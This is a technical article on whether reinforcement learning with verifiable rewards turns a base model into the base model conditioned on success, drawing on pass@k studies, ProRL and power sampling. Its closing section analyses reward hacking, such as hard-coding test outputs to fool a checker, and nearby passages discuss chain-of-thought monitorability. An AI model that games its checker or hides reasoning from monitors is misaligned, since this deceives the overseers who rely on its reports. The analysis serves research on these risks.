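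This divergence also penalizes mistakes only lightly. A model that is right 90% of the time and keeps A and B at a ratio of three to one has a KL(filtered, π) of 0.11 nats. The model that ordinary training produces at 99% success has 0.28 nats, so the less accurate model scores as the better match. Kruszewski and colleagues address this with a family of divergences between the forward and reverse KL, controlled by a single setting. Dymetman reports that settings closer to the forward KL gave more varied answers, but a somewhat smaller share of them were correct.

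## Testing a trained model against the pretrained model conditioned on success

A training recipe and an effective coefficient are little help in predicting which correct answers a trained model writes. Testing whether the model is the base model conditioned on success requires sampling answers from both and comparing them. Published studies have mostly made only parts of this comparison, often using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

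### Comparing correct answers to the same prompt

The comparison should use prompts from the training set, because the training objective applies only to those. For each prompt:

1. Sample many answers from the base model at a temperature of 1, with the same prompt format as in training and without cutting off unlikely tokens.
2. Grade them with the checker from training and keep the correct ones. These are exact samples from the filtered model. Lucky guesses stay in, because training rewarded them too.
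3. Sample and grade answers from the trained model in the same way.
4. Compare the two success rates, and then the two sets of correct answers.

| What to compare | Prediction of exact conditioning | What a mismatch suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Higher after training, with a similar effective coefficient on every prompt | Uneven rises mean that no single β fits; a fall rules out any tilt towards correct answers |
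| Share of each method among correct answers | The same in both sets | If common methods gained, collapse; if a new method appeared, either the base model uses it very rarely or training on other prompts taught it |
| Base model's log-probability of the correct answers | The same spread in both sets | If higher, concentration on answers the base model already favoured; if lower, a style the base model seldom uses |

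Comparing the models' methods requires someone to judge which answers use the same method, preferably without knowing which model wrote them. The sample size needed depends on how much the methods' shares differ between the models. In the earlier three-answer example, ordinary gradient ascent at 90% success splits the correct answers 89% to 11% instead of 75% to 25%. With 100 correct answers from each model, that gap is about 2.6 standard errors. Detecting a drop in a method's share from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,000 correct answers from each model.

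A tester who can compute both models' probabilities can run a sharper test that needs no labels. If the trained model is the tilted distribution, the difference log π(y) − log π₀(y) equals log(μ/A) for every correct answer, where A is the base model's success rate and μ the trained model's. For example, if training raised the success rate from 10% to 50%, the difference should be 1.61 for every correct answer. In the three-answer example at 90% success, the difference should be 0.81 for both correct answers, but it is 0.98 for the common one and 0 for the rare one. Averaging the difference over the trained model's correct answers and subtracting log(μ/A) gives the KL divergence of those answers from the filtered model, which is 0.06 nats in this example.

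Most of the compute goes to samples the base model gets wrong. Collecting 100 correct answers takes about 1,000 samples if the success rate is 10%, and 100,000 if it is 0.1%. At 5,000 tokens per answer, 100,000 samples come to half a billion tokens for one prompt. If the base model fails 1,024 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

The probability test takes less compute because it uses the trained model's answers and needs only a rough value for A. A tenfold error in A shifts the result by 2.3 nats, which hardly matters if long traces depart from the base model by hundreds of nats. But this test can miss methods that the trained model no longer uses. To find those, the tester has to take correct answers from the base model and check whether training made them more probable. Plyusov and colleagues did this for rare correct solutions and found that they became less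 probable.

Sometimes there are no correct answers to compare. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) measured the diversity of solutions from several hosted models. For Claude Opus 5, some diversity values were undefined because the provider refused the requests, including all 1,024 at one level of the Python task.

### What conditioning predicts for pass@k

For one prompt with success rate p, all k answers are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so

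pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

as Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, write it. Any tilt towards correct answers raises p, and with it pass@k for every k. A problem that the base model solves 2% of the time has a pass@256 of 99.4%, and conditioning can only raise that. Since this holds for each trained prompt, the average over trained prompts can't fall either.

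In practice, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and compute the proportion of all possible sets of k answers that contain at least one of them:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This estimate is right on average, but when k equals n it is simply 1 if any answer was correct and 0 otherwise. For a problem with a success rate of 0.3%, a run of 256 answers is close to a coin toss.

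Pass@k can fall while average accuracy rises, but only if the success rate falls on some prompts. Here is a hypothetical pair of problems:

| Problem | Base success rate | Trained success rate | Base pass@256 | Trained pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Harder | 1% | 0.1% | 92.4% | 22.6% |
| Average | 25.5% | 45.1% | 96.2% | 61.3% |

A fall in pass@k on trained prompts is evidence against conditioning, but a rise is only weak evidence for it. Pass@k on one prompt depends only on the success rate, so collapse onto one method doesn't lower it by itself. A model that always repeats one correct solution gets a perfect score. Pass@k can also fall when there is no variety of correct solutions to lose, as Plyusov and colleagues saw in a maze task where every prompt had exactly one correct sequence.

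### Results on problems from the training set

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. They drew up to 1,024 answers per problem, depending on the benchmark, and measured how often at least one was correct. The trained models did better with one answer per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points with 128 answers per problem.

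Those benchmarks use problems outside the training set. Yue and colleagues also tested a model on its own training problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and held out another 821.

| Checkpoint | Pass@1, trained problems | Pass@256, trained problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
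|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Step 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| Step 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| Step 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the trained problems, pass@256 fell by 2.9 points while accuracy more than quadrupled. To raise average accuracy that much, a single tilt would have to multiply the odds of success on every problem by at least 4.3. For a rarely solved problem, this would have about the same effect as making 4.3 times as many attempts. A model tilted this way would therefore match the base model's pass@256 of 67.2% with about 60 attempts, but the final model fell short of that score even with 256.

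Chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if each of the 2,000 problems had a 50% chance of being solved within 256 attempts, the standard error of the difference would be only 1.6 points, and most problems are much more predictable than that. The sampling method is a more serious complication. Yue and colleagues sampled both models at a temperature of 0.6 and cut off the least likely tokens, but the guarantee that a tilt can't lower pass@k holds exactly only for the models' full distributions. The result is therefore strong evidence against conditioning, but not a strict refutation.

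The fall was smaller, or absent, in some of the other runs. Six algorithms reached a pass@256 of between 65.5% and 67.7% on the trained problems, and one of them, Reinforce++, ended slightly above the base model. Adding a KL penalty with coefficient 0.001 to GRPO left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Larger groups helped, since a run with 32 answers per prompt had a higher pass@128 than one with eight, although the 32-answer run was also shorter.

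### Two readings of a fall at large k

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps a model find correct answers more efficiently but adds no fundamentally new reasoning. If the base model solves more problems when both models get many attempts, it is hard to argue that training taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23, including 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

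This seems to support the conditioning view, since conditioning adds no new possibilities. But conditioning also never makes a correct answer less probable, so the lost problems count against that view, at least where training applied the condition. The results fit the looser claim that training mostly re-weights what the base model already writes, without keeping the proportions that conditioning requires. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) notes the same tension between the theory and the loss of variety in trained models.

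A rise in pass@k at large k is just as ambiguous. Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The trained model's pass@k was higher than the base model's at every k tested, so it would meet the pass@k test for conditioning even though it had learned from another model's writing.

To check whether the trained model's reasoning was already available in the base model, Yue and colleagues took 16 answers from each model to two AIME problems and measured their probability under the base model, averaged per token. The trained model's answers had probabilities similar to those of the base model's more probable answers. This suggests that the base model already used a similar style, but it doesn't test conditioning, which predicts a match with the base model's correct answers. The plots mixed correct and incorrect answers, and if correct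 answers tend to be more probable, conditioning would produce the same shift toward higher probability.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the view that training added little to the pretrained model. It concludes that training changed the final output distribution but not the model's internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning.

### Replies to Yue and colleagues

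*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) summarises several replies. Wen and colleagues argue that a correct final answer is too weak a standard, and that training increases the number of answers with valid reasoning. Lucky guesses become a concern at large k, although Yue and colleagues checked some of the hardest solved problems by hand. Among those from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 and the trained model for 23 of 25.

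The relevant measure for the conditioning view is the share of correct answers to the same prompt that have valid reasoning. Conditioning on the final answer can produce more valid solutions, but it doesn't change this share.

Other replies examine which problems the model gets worse at after training. At large k, pass@k depends mostly on problems that the base model solves with low but nonzero probability. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that if training lowers success on enough of these problems, the base model must overtake the trained model as k grows, and that otherwise it need not. This can reconcile Yue and colleagues' results with reports that prolonged training keeps the trained model ahead.

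*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) uses the base model's behaviour to sort problems into easy, reachable, boundary and out-of-reach groups. It predicts that the losses fall on the boundary problems, where the model may settle on a wrong approach during training before it samples a rare correct one. Little can be lost on out-of-reach problems. A test of conditioning should therefore report results separately for each level of the base model's success rate, because gains in one group can offset losses in another when results are averaged.

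Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, question whether pass@k measures what training added. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Accuracy rose from 10.3% to 19.8%, but pass@256 was almost the same for the base model (61.6%) and the trained one (61.4%).

They then built a hybrid that compares the two models' most likely choices at each token. If the choices differ, it uses the trained model's choice, and otherwise it samples from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the hybrid recovered about nine tenths of the gain in accuracy. At k = 256 it solved 67.5% of the problems, 6.1 points more than the trained model (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). Mixing whole answers from the two models, in proportions that gave the same accuracy, reached 61.5%.

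So the trained model's decisions were useful on problems where its own pass@256 was zero. Zhang and colleagues don't conclude that training created reasoning the base model lacked. The interval for the hybrid's 5.9-point lead over the base model includes zero, and the hybrid runs two models for every token.

### Problems outside the training set

The theorem doesn't apply to held-out prompts, so a fall in pass@k on AIME doesn't show that the trained model differs from the tilted distribution on its training prompts. The fall does matter for predicting the model's behaviour on new prompts by conditioning the base model on success, because that method assumes the tilt carries over to them.

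In the Omni-MATH run, gains on the trained problems carried over to held-out problems at first, but later gains mostly did not. By step 150, accuracy had risen by about 15 points on held-out problems and 16 on trained ones. Over the next 300 steps, it rose by another 16.4 points on the trained problems but only 3.2 on the held-out ones, while held-out pass@256 fell by 4.4 points. The later steps seem to have taught the model mostly about the 2,000 trained problems, with little that helped it solve others.

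Zhang and colleagues' results allow a more specific check. Their trained model consistently opened its answers with "Alright", while the base model opened in many different ways. When they forced the base model to begin with "Alright", its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%. Conditioning on success multiplies an opening's share by the success rate after that opening, divided by the overall success rate, so on these averages it would make "Alright" about 1.3 times as common. The base model would already have to use "Alright" about three quarters of the time for conditioning to make it universal.

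The factor will vary from problem to problem, but a change this large suggests that training spread a habit to new prompts well beyond what success on them would justify. The same calculation works for any feature a tester can force or count, such as a heading, a method or the length of an answer. The trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's 3,248. To learn whether conditioning could explain the difference, a tester would need the average length of the base model's correct answers.

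### Sharpening the base model without training

Another approach is to build a modified version of the base model without reinforcement learning and see whether it does as well as the trained one. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the base model's probability for each complete text to a power α and renormalise:

P(y) = π₀(y)^α / Z.

With α = 4, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. This uses no checker or other information about which answers are correct.

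Sampling each token at a low temperature doesn't give the power distribution. Suppose one opening leads to a single text with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three texts with a probability of 20% each. With α = 2, the power distribution gives the first opening a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the second 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it favours the first. Low-temperature sampling squares the total probability of each opening, which gives 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so it favours the second.

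Karan and Du approximate sampling from the power distribution, because exact sampling would require an infeasible sum over all texts. They start from a draft, choose a random position, and have the model rewrite everything after it. They accept or reject the rewrite with a probability that depends on how likely each version is under the base model. They build the answer in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten attempted rewrites per block. On one mathematics benchmark, this generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a method with similar accuracy that runs 7 to 40 times faster.

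| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The GRPO model was trained only on mathematics problems, so MATH500 is the benchmark closest to its training. Power sampling recovered 87% of GRPO's accuracy gain on MATH500, though low-temperature sampling alone recovered 67%. At large k, power sampling matched the base model's pass@k, while GRPO fell below it.

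These results show how accurate a base model can be with better sampling, but they don't show that GRPO conditioned the model on success. In the three-answer example, an α of 4 raises the probability of the wrong answer from 60% to 94% and the ratio between the probabilities of the two correct answers from 3 to 81. Sharpening improves accuracy only when the more probable texts are usually correct.

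Sharpening and conditioning are competing descriptions of a trained model, and comparing its probabilities with the base model's can distinguish them. In a plot of the trained model's log-probability for each correct answer to a prompt against the base model's, the points should fall on a straight line with a slope of 1 under conditioning and α under power sharpening. In the three-answer example, ordinary gradient ascent has a slope of about 1.9 at 90% success, which is between 1 and α.

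Karan and Du found that GRPO's answers to MATH500 were concentrated among those most probable under the base model, more so than the power samples were. This suggests sharpening, although this plot, too, included incorrect answers.

On harder problems, sharpening explains much less. Zhang and colleagues ran power sampling with the same α on three base models, and on MATH-500 it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning over sampling at a temperature of 0.6. This stronger baseline accounts for part of the difference from Karan and Du's figure. On AIME, power sampling did no better than always choosing the most likely token, and 22% of its outputs ended without a final answer, compared with 12% for ordinary sampling. The sampler may work badly on long texts, so the AIME results are better evidence against power sampling than against sharpening as a description of what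 training does.

### Models trained to match the filtered model

Kruszewski and colleagues come closest to building the conditional distribution. They trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem-proving model on about 10,000 Lean problems, with the filtered model as the target. They compared this method with GRPO and others on 200 held-out problems, sampling 256 proofs per problem at temperature 1. Lean checks every step, so lucky guesses are not a concern.

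GRPO without a penalty started with much higher accuracy than the base model, but the base model overtook it by k = 16. When Kruszewski and colleagues used a divergence nearer to the forward KL, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every k and had the best pass@256 of all the methods, which is the pattern conditioning predicts. When they moved the divergence almost to the reverse KL, accuracy rose to GRPO's level, but the trained model again fell behind the base model at large k.

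They also found that GRPO made many medium and hard problems easy but left others without a single correct proof in 256 attempts. The model trained with the more forward divergence improved on fewer problems, and only three became unsolved. GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.1 had similar results. Yue and colleagues' penalty, which didn't preserve pass@k, was a hundred times weaker.

The models that kept the most coverage were still far from the filtered model, which would prove on the first attempt any theorem the base model could prove at all. Across the methods, models that used a wider variety of lemmas in their proofs tended to have a higher pass@256 but a lower pass@1, a trade-off that exact conditioning doesn't involve.

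## Judging long runs and the reasoning text they produce

In the 450-step Omni-MATH run, the trained model could no longer solve some of the problems that its base model could solve in 256 attempts. Other developers train for thousands of steps, and the best-known argument that longer training changes this result comes from ProRL (2025), NVIDIA's recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning. NVIDIA reported that long training expanded the set of problems its model could solve, especially puzzles on which the starting model did badly.

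### ProRL and its starting model

*Scaling Up RL*, from the same team, describes the training of the first ProRL model. The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had already been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, so "base model" here means that checkpoint. The training set had about 136,000 prompts in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, and for most of the training the model wrote 16 answers per prompt, each limited to about 8,000 tokens. The team trained in eight successive runs and replaced the reference model when validation scores fell or stopped rising. Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

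No single conditional distribution describes the target of this procedure. More than half of the prompts had graded rewards, such as the fraction of tests a program passed, and with such a small coefficient, training on these rewards favours the best score over a merely good one. The team also changed the objective along the way by adding instruction-following data in the third run, penalising answers that didn't end properly in the fourth, and raising the token limit in the eighth.

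Some of the gain on puzzles came from learning the right format, because the starting model often put its answer in a mathematical box instead of the tags the checker required. This part of the gain fits the conditioning view well, since the checker rejected badly formatted answers and a model conditioned on success would therefore always use the right format.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared ProRL models with the starting model question by question, using a checker that accepted more answer formats. They drew up to 8,192 answers per question in mathematics and up to 2,048 in other subjects. ProRL v2, trained for 3,000 steps, solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve.

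Chance explains some of these differences. If a model answers a question correctly once in 10,000 attempts, and we draw two batches of 8,192 answers from it, almost half the time only one batch will contain a correct answer. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, and 48 against 175 is more than eight standard deviations from an even split.

That count leaves out the logic puzzles, where ProRL improved most. On a hard graph-colouring task, the starting model answered 12% of questions correctly in one attempt and ProRL answered 96%, but both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts shown. On a leg-counting task, the starting model overtook ProRL, solving 40% of questions within 1,024 attempts compared with ProRL's 30%. Long training therefore let the model solve problems on a few tasks that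 the starting model missed even with many attempts, but many of its largest gains were on problems the starting model could already solve occasionally.

Another part of the gain comes from finishing more answers within the token limit. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with their starting models and separated this gain from gains in accuracy among finished answers. At the 8,000-token limit, ProRL v2's whole gain on physics problems came from finishing more often. Across the 20 models, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any test set, after subtracting the problems that only the starting model solved. Yang counted a problem as unsolved if a model finished eight answers and all were wrong. This is a weak standard, since a model with a 30% success rate fails eight times in a row about 6% of the time. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained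 model had solved, 3.5% still counted as newly solved after more sampling or a reading of the solutions.

### When a long run stops improving

In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training ProRL v2 after its scores had levelled off at 3,000 steps. They compared the original 16 answers per prompt with 512.

| Further training | Answers per prompt | Answers sampled | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles |
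|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 535 steps | 16 | 10.4 million | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 107 steps | 512 | 11.2 million | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 191 steps | 512 | 20.0 million | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With about the same number of sampled answers, the larger groups scored higher on all three, but only by about a point. Liu and colleagues attribute the plateau to correct answers that small groups miss. They derive how one update changes the total probability of correct tokens, and find that sampled tokens can only raise it, while unsampled tokens can lower it. The effect of the unsampled tokens shrinks as groups grow. In their simulation, no correct token ended up less probable than at the start when groups were very large.

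A plateau is therefore poor evidence that a run has reached the optimum of its objective. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%.

### Tasks that the starting model almost never solves

Nobody knows exactly what ProRL's starting model saw in pretraining, so it's hard to tell whether a skill is new or one the model already had but rarely used. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this uncertainty by training models with 100 million parameters on synthetic arithmetic problems. Pretraining covered problems that need 2 to 10 operations. On these, reinforcement learning raised accuracy but not pass@128, which was already near its maximum. Reinforcement learning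 on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20.

The starting model's pass@128 was above zero for 11 to 14 operations and close to zero for 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues call the improvements true capability gains. But on the trained problems, any tilt towards correct answers would raise pass@128, so those gains are compatible with conditioning. The gains at 15 to 20 operations show that the training carried over to longer problems, which the theorem doesn't cover.

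They also varied how often pretraining included simple problems set in a second context, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning failed to carry over to the second context when these problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data. At 1%, it carried over even to problems with 20 operations.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) started from a harder case, using a benchmark called DELTA that includes puzzles requiring programs in an invented language. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Training with a right-or-wrong reward made no progress, because a group of attempts with no success produces no update. As a warm-up, Sun and colleagues rewarded the fraction of tests each program passed, then returned to the right-or-wrong reward. For about 450 more steps the model still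 succeeded less than 1% of the time, and then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%. On a harder family of puzzles, the same warm-up left the success rate at zero.

The partial reward used in the warm-up makes correct programs easier to find, and in the ideal case it doesn't change the final target, which is still the model conditioned on success. Fully correct programs all pass every test, so a tilt towards the fraction of tests passed multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and keeps their relative proportions unchanged. If training then removes the incorrect programs, the result is the same filtered model as before.

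The 2026 paper *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* changes the starting point by using a teacher's guidance on a few problems that the model never solves, so that later groups contain some successes. The reasoning that training then reinforces comes partly from the teacher.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, calculated the starting success rate exactly. Their small models played text puzzles in which a familiar tool usually works, but sometimes the rule has changed and a different tool is needed. After two failures, switching tools is more likely to work. The researchers controlled how often the pretraining games showed this switch.

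When the switch appeared in 1 of 232 such decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Training cut the model's small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half, although a tilt towards reward would have raised it. But with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch at the 1-in-232 level. The best predictor of whether a run would learn the switch was the expected number of groups with at least one winning switch. A run had even odds of learning it when that number was about 35.

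| Task | Evidence about the starting model | Success rate before training |
|---|---|---|
| 48 questions gained by ProRL v2 | No success in up to 8,192 samples in mathematics or 2,048 elsewhere | Could be as high as 0.04% or 0.15% |
| Arithmetic with 11 to 14 operations | pass@128 above zero | Above zero |
| Arithmetic with 15 to 20 operations | pass@128 near zero | Too small to measure well |
| DELTA puzzles | No success in 128 samples on each of 100 problems | Could be 2.3% on one problem, or 0.02% on average |
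| Switching tools | Exact calculation | Small but above zero |

The upper limits in the table are at 95% confidence. None of these studies shows that a success rate is exactly zero, and sampling alone cannot show this. However, Wu and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens when sampling, which can make an answer impossible to sample even though the full model gives it a positive probability.

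### Why a long run is more than one update

The filtered model includes every correct answer that the base model could write, however rare, but training can only reinforce answers that are sampled. Suppose that a problem requires three techniques, and that the base model uses each of them once in 1,000 attempts, independently. It then solves the problem once in a billion attempts. With a β of 0.001, the target of a single update solves the problem practically every time. But a batch of 8,192 answers from the base model has only about a 1 in 120,000 chance of containing a correct one.

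Suppose the training set also has easier problems that need just one of the techniques. About eight of every 8,192 answers to such a problem will use the right technique, so training can reinforce it. If the model learns to use each technique half the time, including on the hard problem, it will solve that problem once in eight attempts. A group of 16 answers then has an 88% chance of containing a success.

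This works because each round samples from a model that earlier rounds have changed. It also requires something to reinforce along the way, such as success on easier problems, partial credit, or a step that the rare answer shares with more common correct ones. If the only training problem is the hard one and the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, training has nothing to reinforce until the first success.

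Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested the value of this accumulated progress by dividing a fixed training budget into separate runs, each starting again from the base model. With a single run, 9 of 10 experiments learned to switch tools, compared with 7, 5 and 3 when the budget was split into two, four and eight runs. They also found that 100 steps of training made a winning switch six times as likely on problems the model saw eight times. In one run, the model never tried the switch for one of the game's nine rules, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the general habit from the other rules.

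The order in which a run finds correct answers can also affect which ones it ends up using. In the three-technique example, another correct method might be just as probable under the base model but have no easier problems leading to it. The filtered model would use both methods equally, but a real run would probably find only the one that easier problems lead to and keep reinforcing it. So a run that reaches an answer one update could not practically find may still not use correct answers in the filtered model's proportions.

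### What conditioning predicts about reasoning traces

An outcome reward doesn't depend on the reasoning trace, so the filtered model would reason as the base model does when it succeeds, with the same digressions, mixed languages and harmless mistakes. Conditioning makes a feature of the traces more common only if traces with that feature lead to success more often.

Exact gradient ascent does not directly push a feature that is unrelated to success up or down. If a phrase is equally common in correct and incorrect answers to a prompt, the pushes on its probability cancel out on average. In a sampled group they usually don't cancel exactly, so the phrase can become more or less common by chance, and these small changes can add up over thousands of steps. Because weights are shared, learning something else can also change how common the phrase is.

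Wu and colleagues provide evidence of a large change in style. They calculated how probable reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were under ProRL and its starting model. On olympiad questions that only ProRL solved, the log-probability of DeepSeek-R1's traces was higher under ProRL by about 0.1 nats per token, or 100 nats over 1,000 tokens. Conditioning could not produce an increase this large. If the starting model solves a question once in 10,000 attempts, conditioning on a correct answer raises the log-probability of each correct text by at most 9.2 nats.

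On AIME 2024 questions that only the starting model solved, DeepSeek-R1's traces became less probable after training, by about 0.11 nats per token. Conditioning never makes a correct text less probable, so if these traces reached the right answer, this result is also evidence against the conditioning view. These were test questions, so the result doesn't show what happened on the training prompts. It does suggest that the starting model's successes would be a poor basis for predicting ProRL's reasoning text.

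### Changes in length

Reinforcement learning can make reasoning longer or shorter. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's answers to mathematics problems averaged 6,479 tokens, down from 10,422 for its starting model. For the 32-billion-parameter model from *DAPO*, the average rose from 1,426 to 4,989. According to Yang, this happens because training moves answers towards the length that earns the most reward within the token limit.

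A token limit is part of the grader, because an unfinished answer scores zero. The filtered model is then the base model conditioned on being right and finishing within the limit. When the base model often runs out of tokens, conditioning should shorten answers, as happened with ProRL. In Yang's small training run, backtracking words such as "wait" became half as common per answer. Accuracy didn't change on problems that the model finished both before and after training, so the backtracking it dropped was apparently unnecessary.

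Growth in length is harder to explain by conditioning. If the base model's answers to a prompt average L tokens and a fraction p of them are correct, the correct ones can average at most L/p tokens, because they can't contain more text than all the answers together. DAPO's starting model averaged 1,426 tokens and 43% accuracy. For a prompt with those values, the limit is about 3,300 tokens, and the trained model averaged 4,989. These figures don't rule out conditioning, because they are averages over several benchmarks and the limit is higher on harder prompts. A tester with samples from the base model can apply the limit to each prompt.

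Some growth in answer length is plainly a fault. During ProRL's third run, answers suddenly became longer, mainly because the model repeated itself and failed to stop, so NVIDIA added the penalty for answers that didn't end properly.

### Mixed languages and illegible text

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces were often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The traces also grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens during training. DeepSeek links the mixing to the base model's training on large amounts of text in both languages.

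Conditioning allows some language mixing for this reason, but it limits how much the mixing can grow. Suppose that the base model mixes languages in 2% of its answers to a prompt, and that these answers are correct 12% of the time, compared with 10% overall. Conditioning on success would raise the share of mixed answers to only 2.4%. Conditioning could explain frequent mixing only if the base model's correct answers already mixed languages frequently.

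When training DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the reasoning text in one language, which slightly lowered performance. Mixing languages may have helped a little, or the extra reward may have competed with the reward for accuracy.

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, studied 14 reasoning models and found illegible passages in the reasoning traces of most of them, with Claude models as the exception. Their final answers remained readable. The traces became less legible on harder questions. When Jose made a model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, so the model seems to use the illegible text. But when a model answered the same question repeatedly, the attempts with less legible reasoning were no more accurate.

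These two results are compatible, because removing part of a trace can damage the reasoning even if the same content would have worked just as well in plain language. The second result matters more for the conditioning view, because if illegible answers succeed no more often than legible ones, conditioning on success would not make them more common.

### Other explanations for strange traces

A strange trace from a trained model may not be a result of reinforcement learning, since the base model may already write such text. Yang examined a sample of reasoning steps that seemed new after training, and nine out of ten of the steps that a human reader confirmed also appeared in the starting model's samples. Length is another possible cause. Hard questions lead to long traces, which are more likely to contain an odd passage, so a fair comparison needs traces of similar length on the same questions.

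Supervised training is a third possibility. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model on long reasoning traces before reinforcement learning as common practice. ProRL's starting model had learned its style of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 in this way. Comparing ProRL with a purely pretrained model would therefore mix the effects of supervised fine-tuning with those of reinforcement learning.

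In some runs, the reward may also have accidentally depended on the traces. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders could read the traces during part of recent OpenAI models' training, and that Anthropic had also graded traces by mistake. In such runs, two correct answers may have received different rewards because their traces differed. If they did, the filtered model would be the wrong comparison, since even a slight difference in reward matters when β is small.

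A readable trace can still leave out reasoning that affects the answer. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a forum post, quotes OpenAI's system card for Astra as reporting that the model's traces contain less evidence of misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Reinforcement learning may be the cause, but OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* also names data sources and continued scaling as possible threats to monitorability. A newer model may, for example, write down less of its reasoning because it started from a stronger base model. To measure the effect of reinforcement learning, a tester has to compare checkpoints of the same model from before and after that stage of training.

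## Checking what the penalty protects when the reward is wrong

So far, a correct answer has meant one that the checker accepts, but checkers make mistakes. A program can pass every test by hard-coding the expected outputs, and a model acting as judge can give full marks to a useless reply. Reward hacking means exploiting such mistakes, and many developers use a KL penalty to prevent it. Even if the penalty worked perfectly, training would produce the base model conditioned on its answers being accepted, and that model may still exploit the checker's mistakes.

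### How much the filtered model cheats

Suppose the base model solves a programming task properly 5% of the time and fools the checker 0.1% of the time. The checker then accepts 5.1% of its answers. The filtered model keeps the same ratio of proper solutions to cheats, so about 2% (0.1/5.1) of its accepted answers are cheats. The tilted distribution has the same share of cheats among its accepted answers at every β. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this result as the baseline for measuring what training adds.

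The share stays the same, but the amount of cheating does not. The base model cheats once in 1,000 answers and the filtered model once in 50, because filtering makes every accepted answer about 20 times as common. On harder tasks the share is also higher:

| Base model solves the task properly | Base model fools the checker | Cheating share after conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 17% |
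| 0.05% | 0.1% | 67% |
| Never | 0.1% | 100% |

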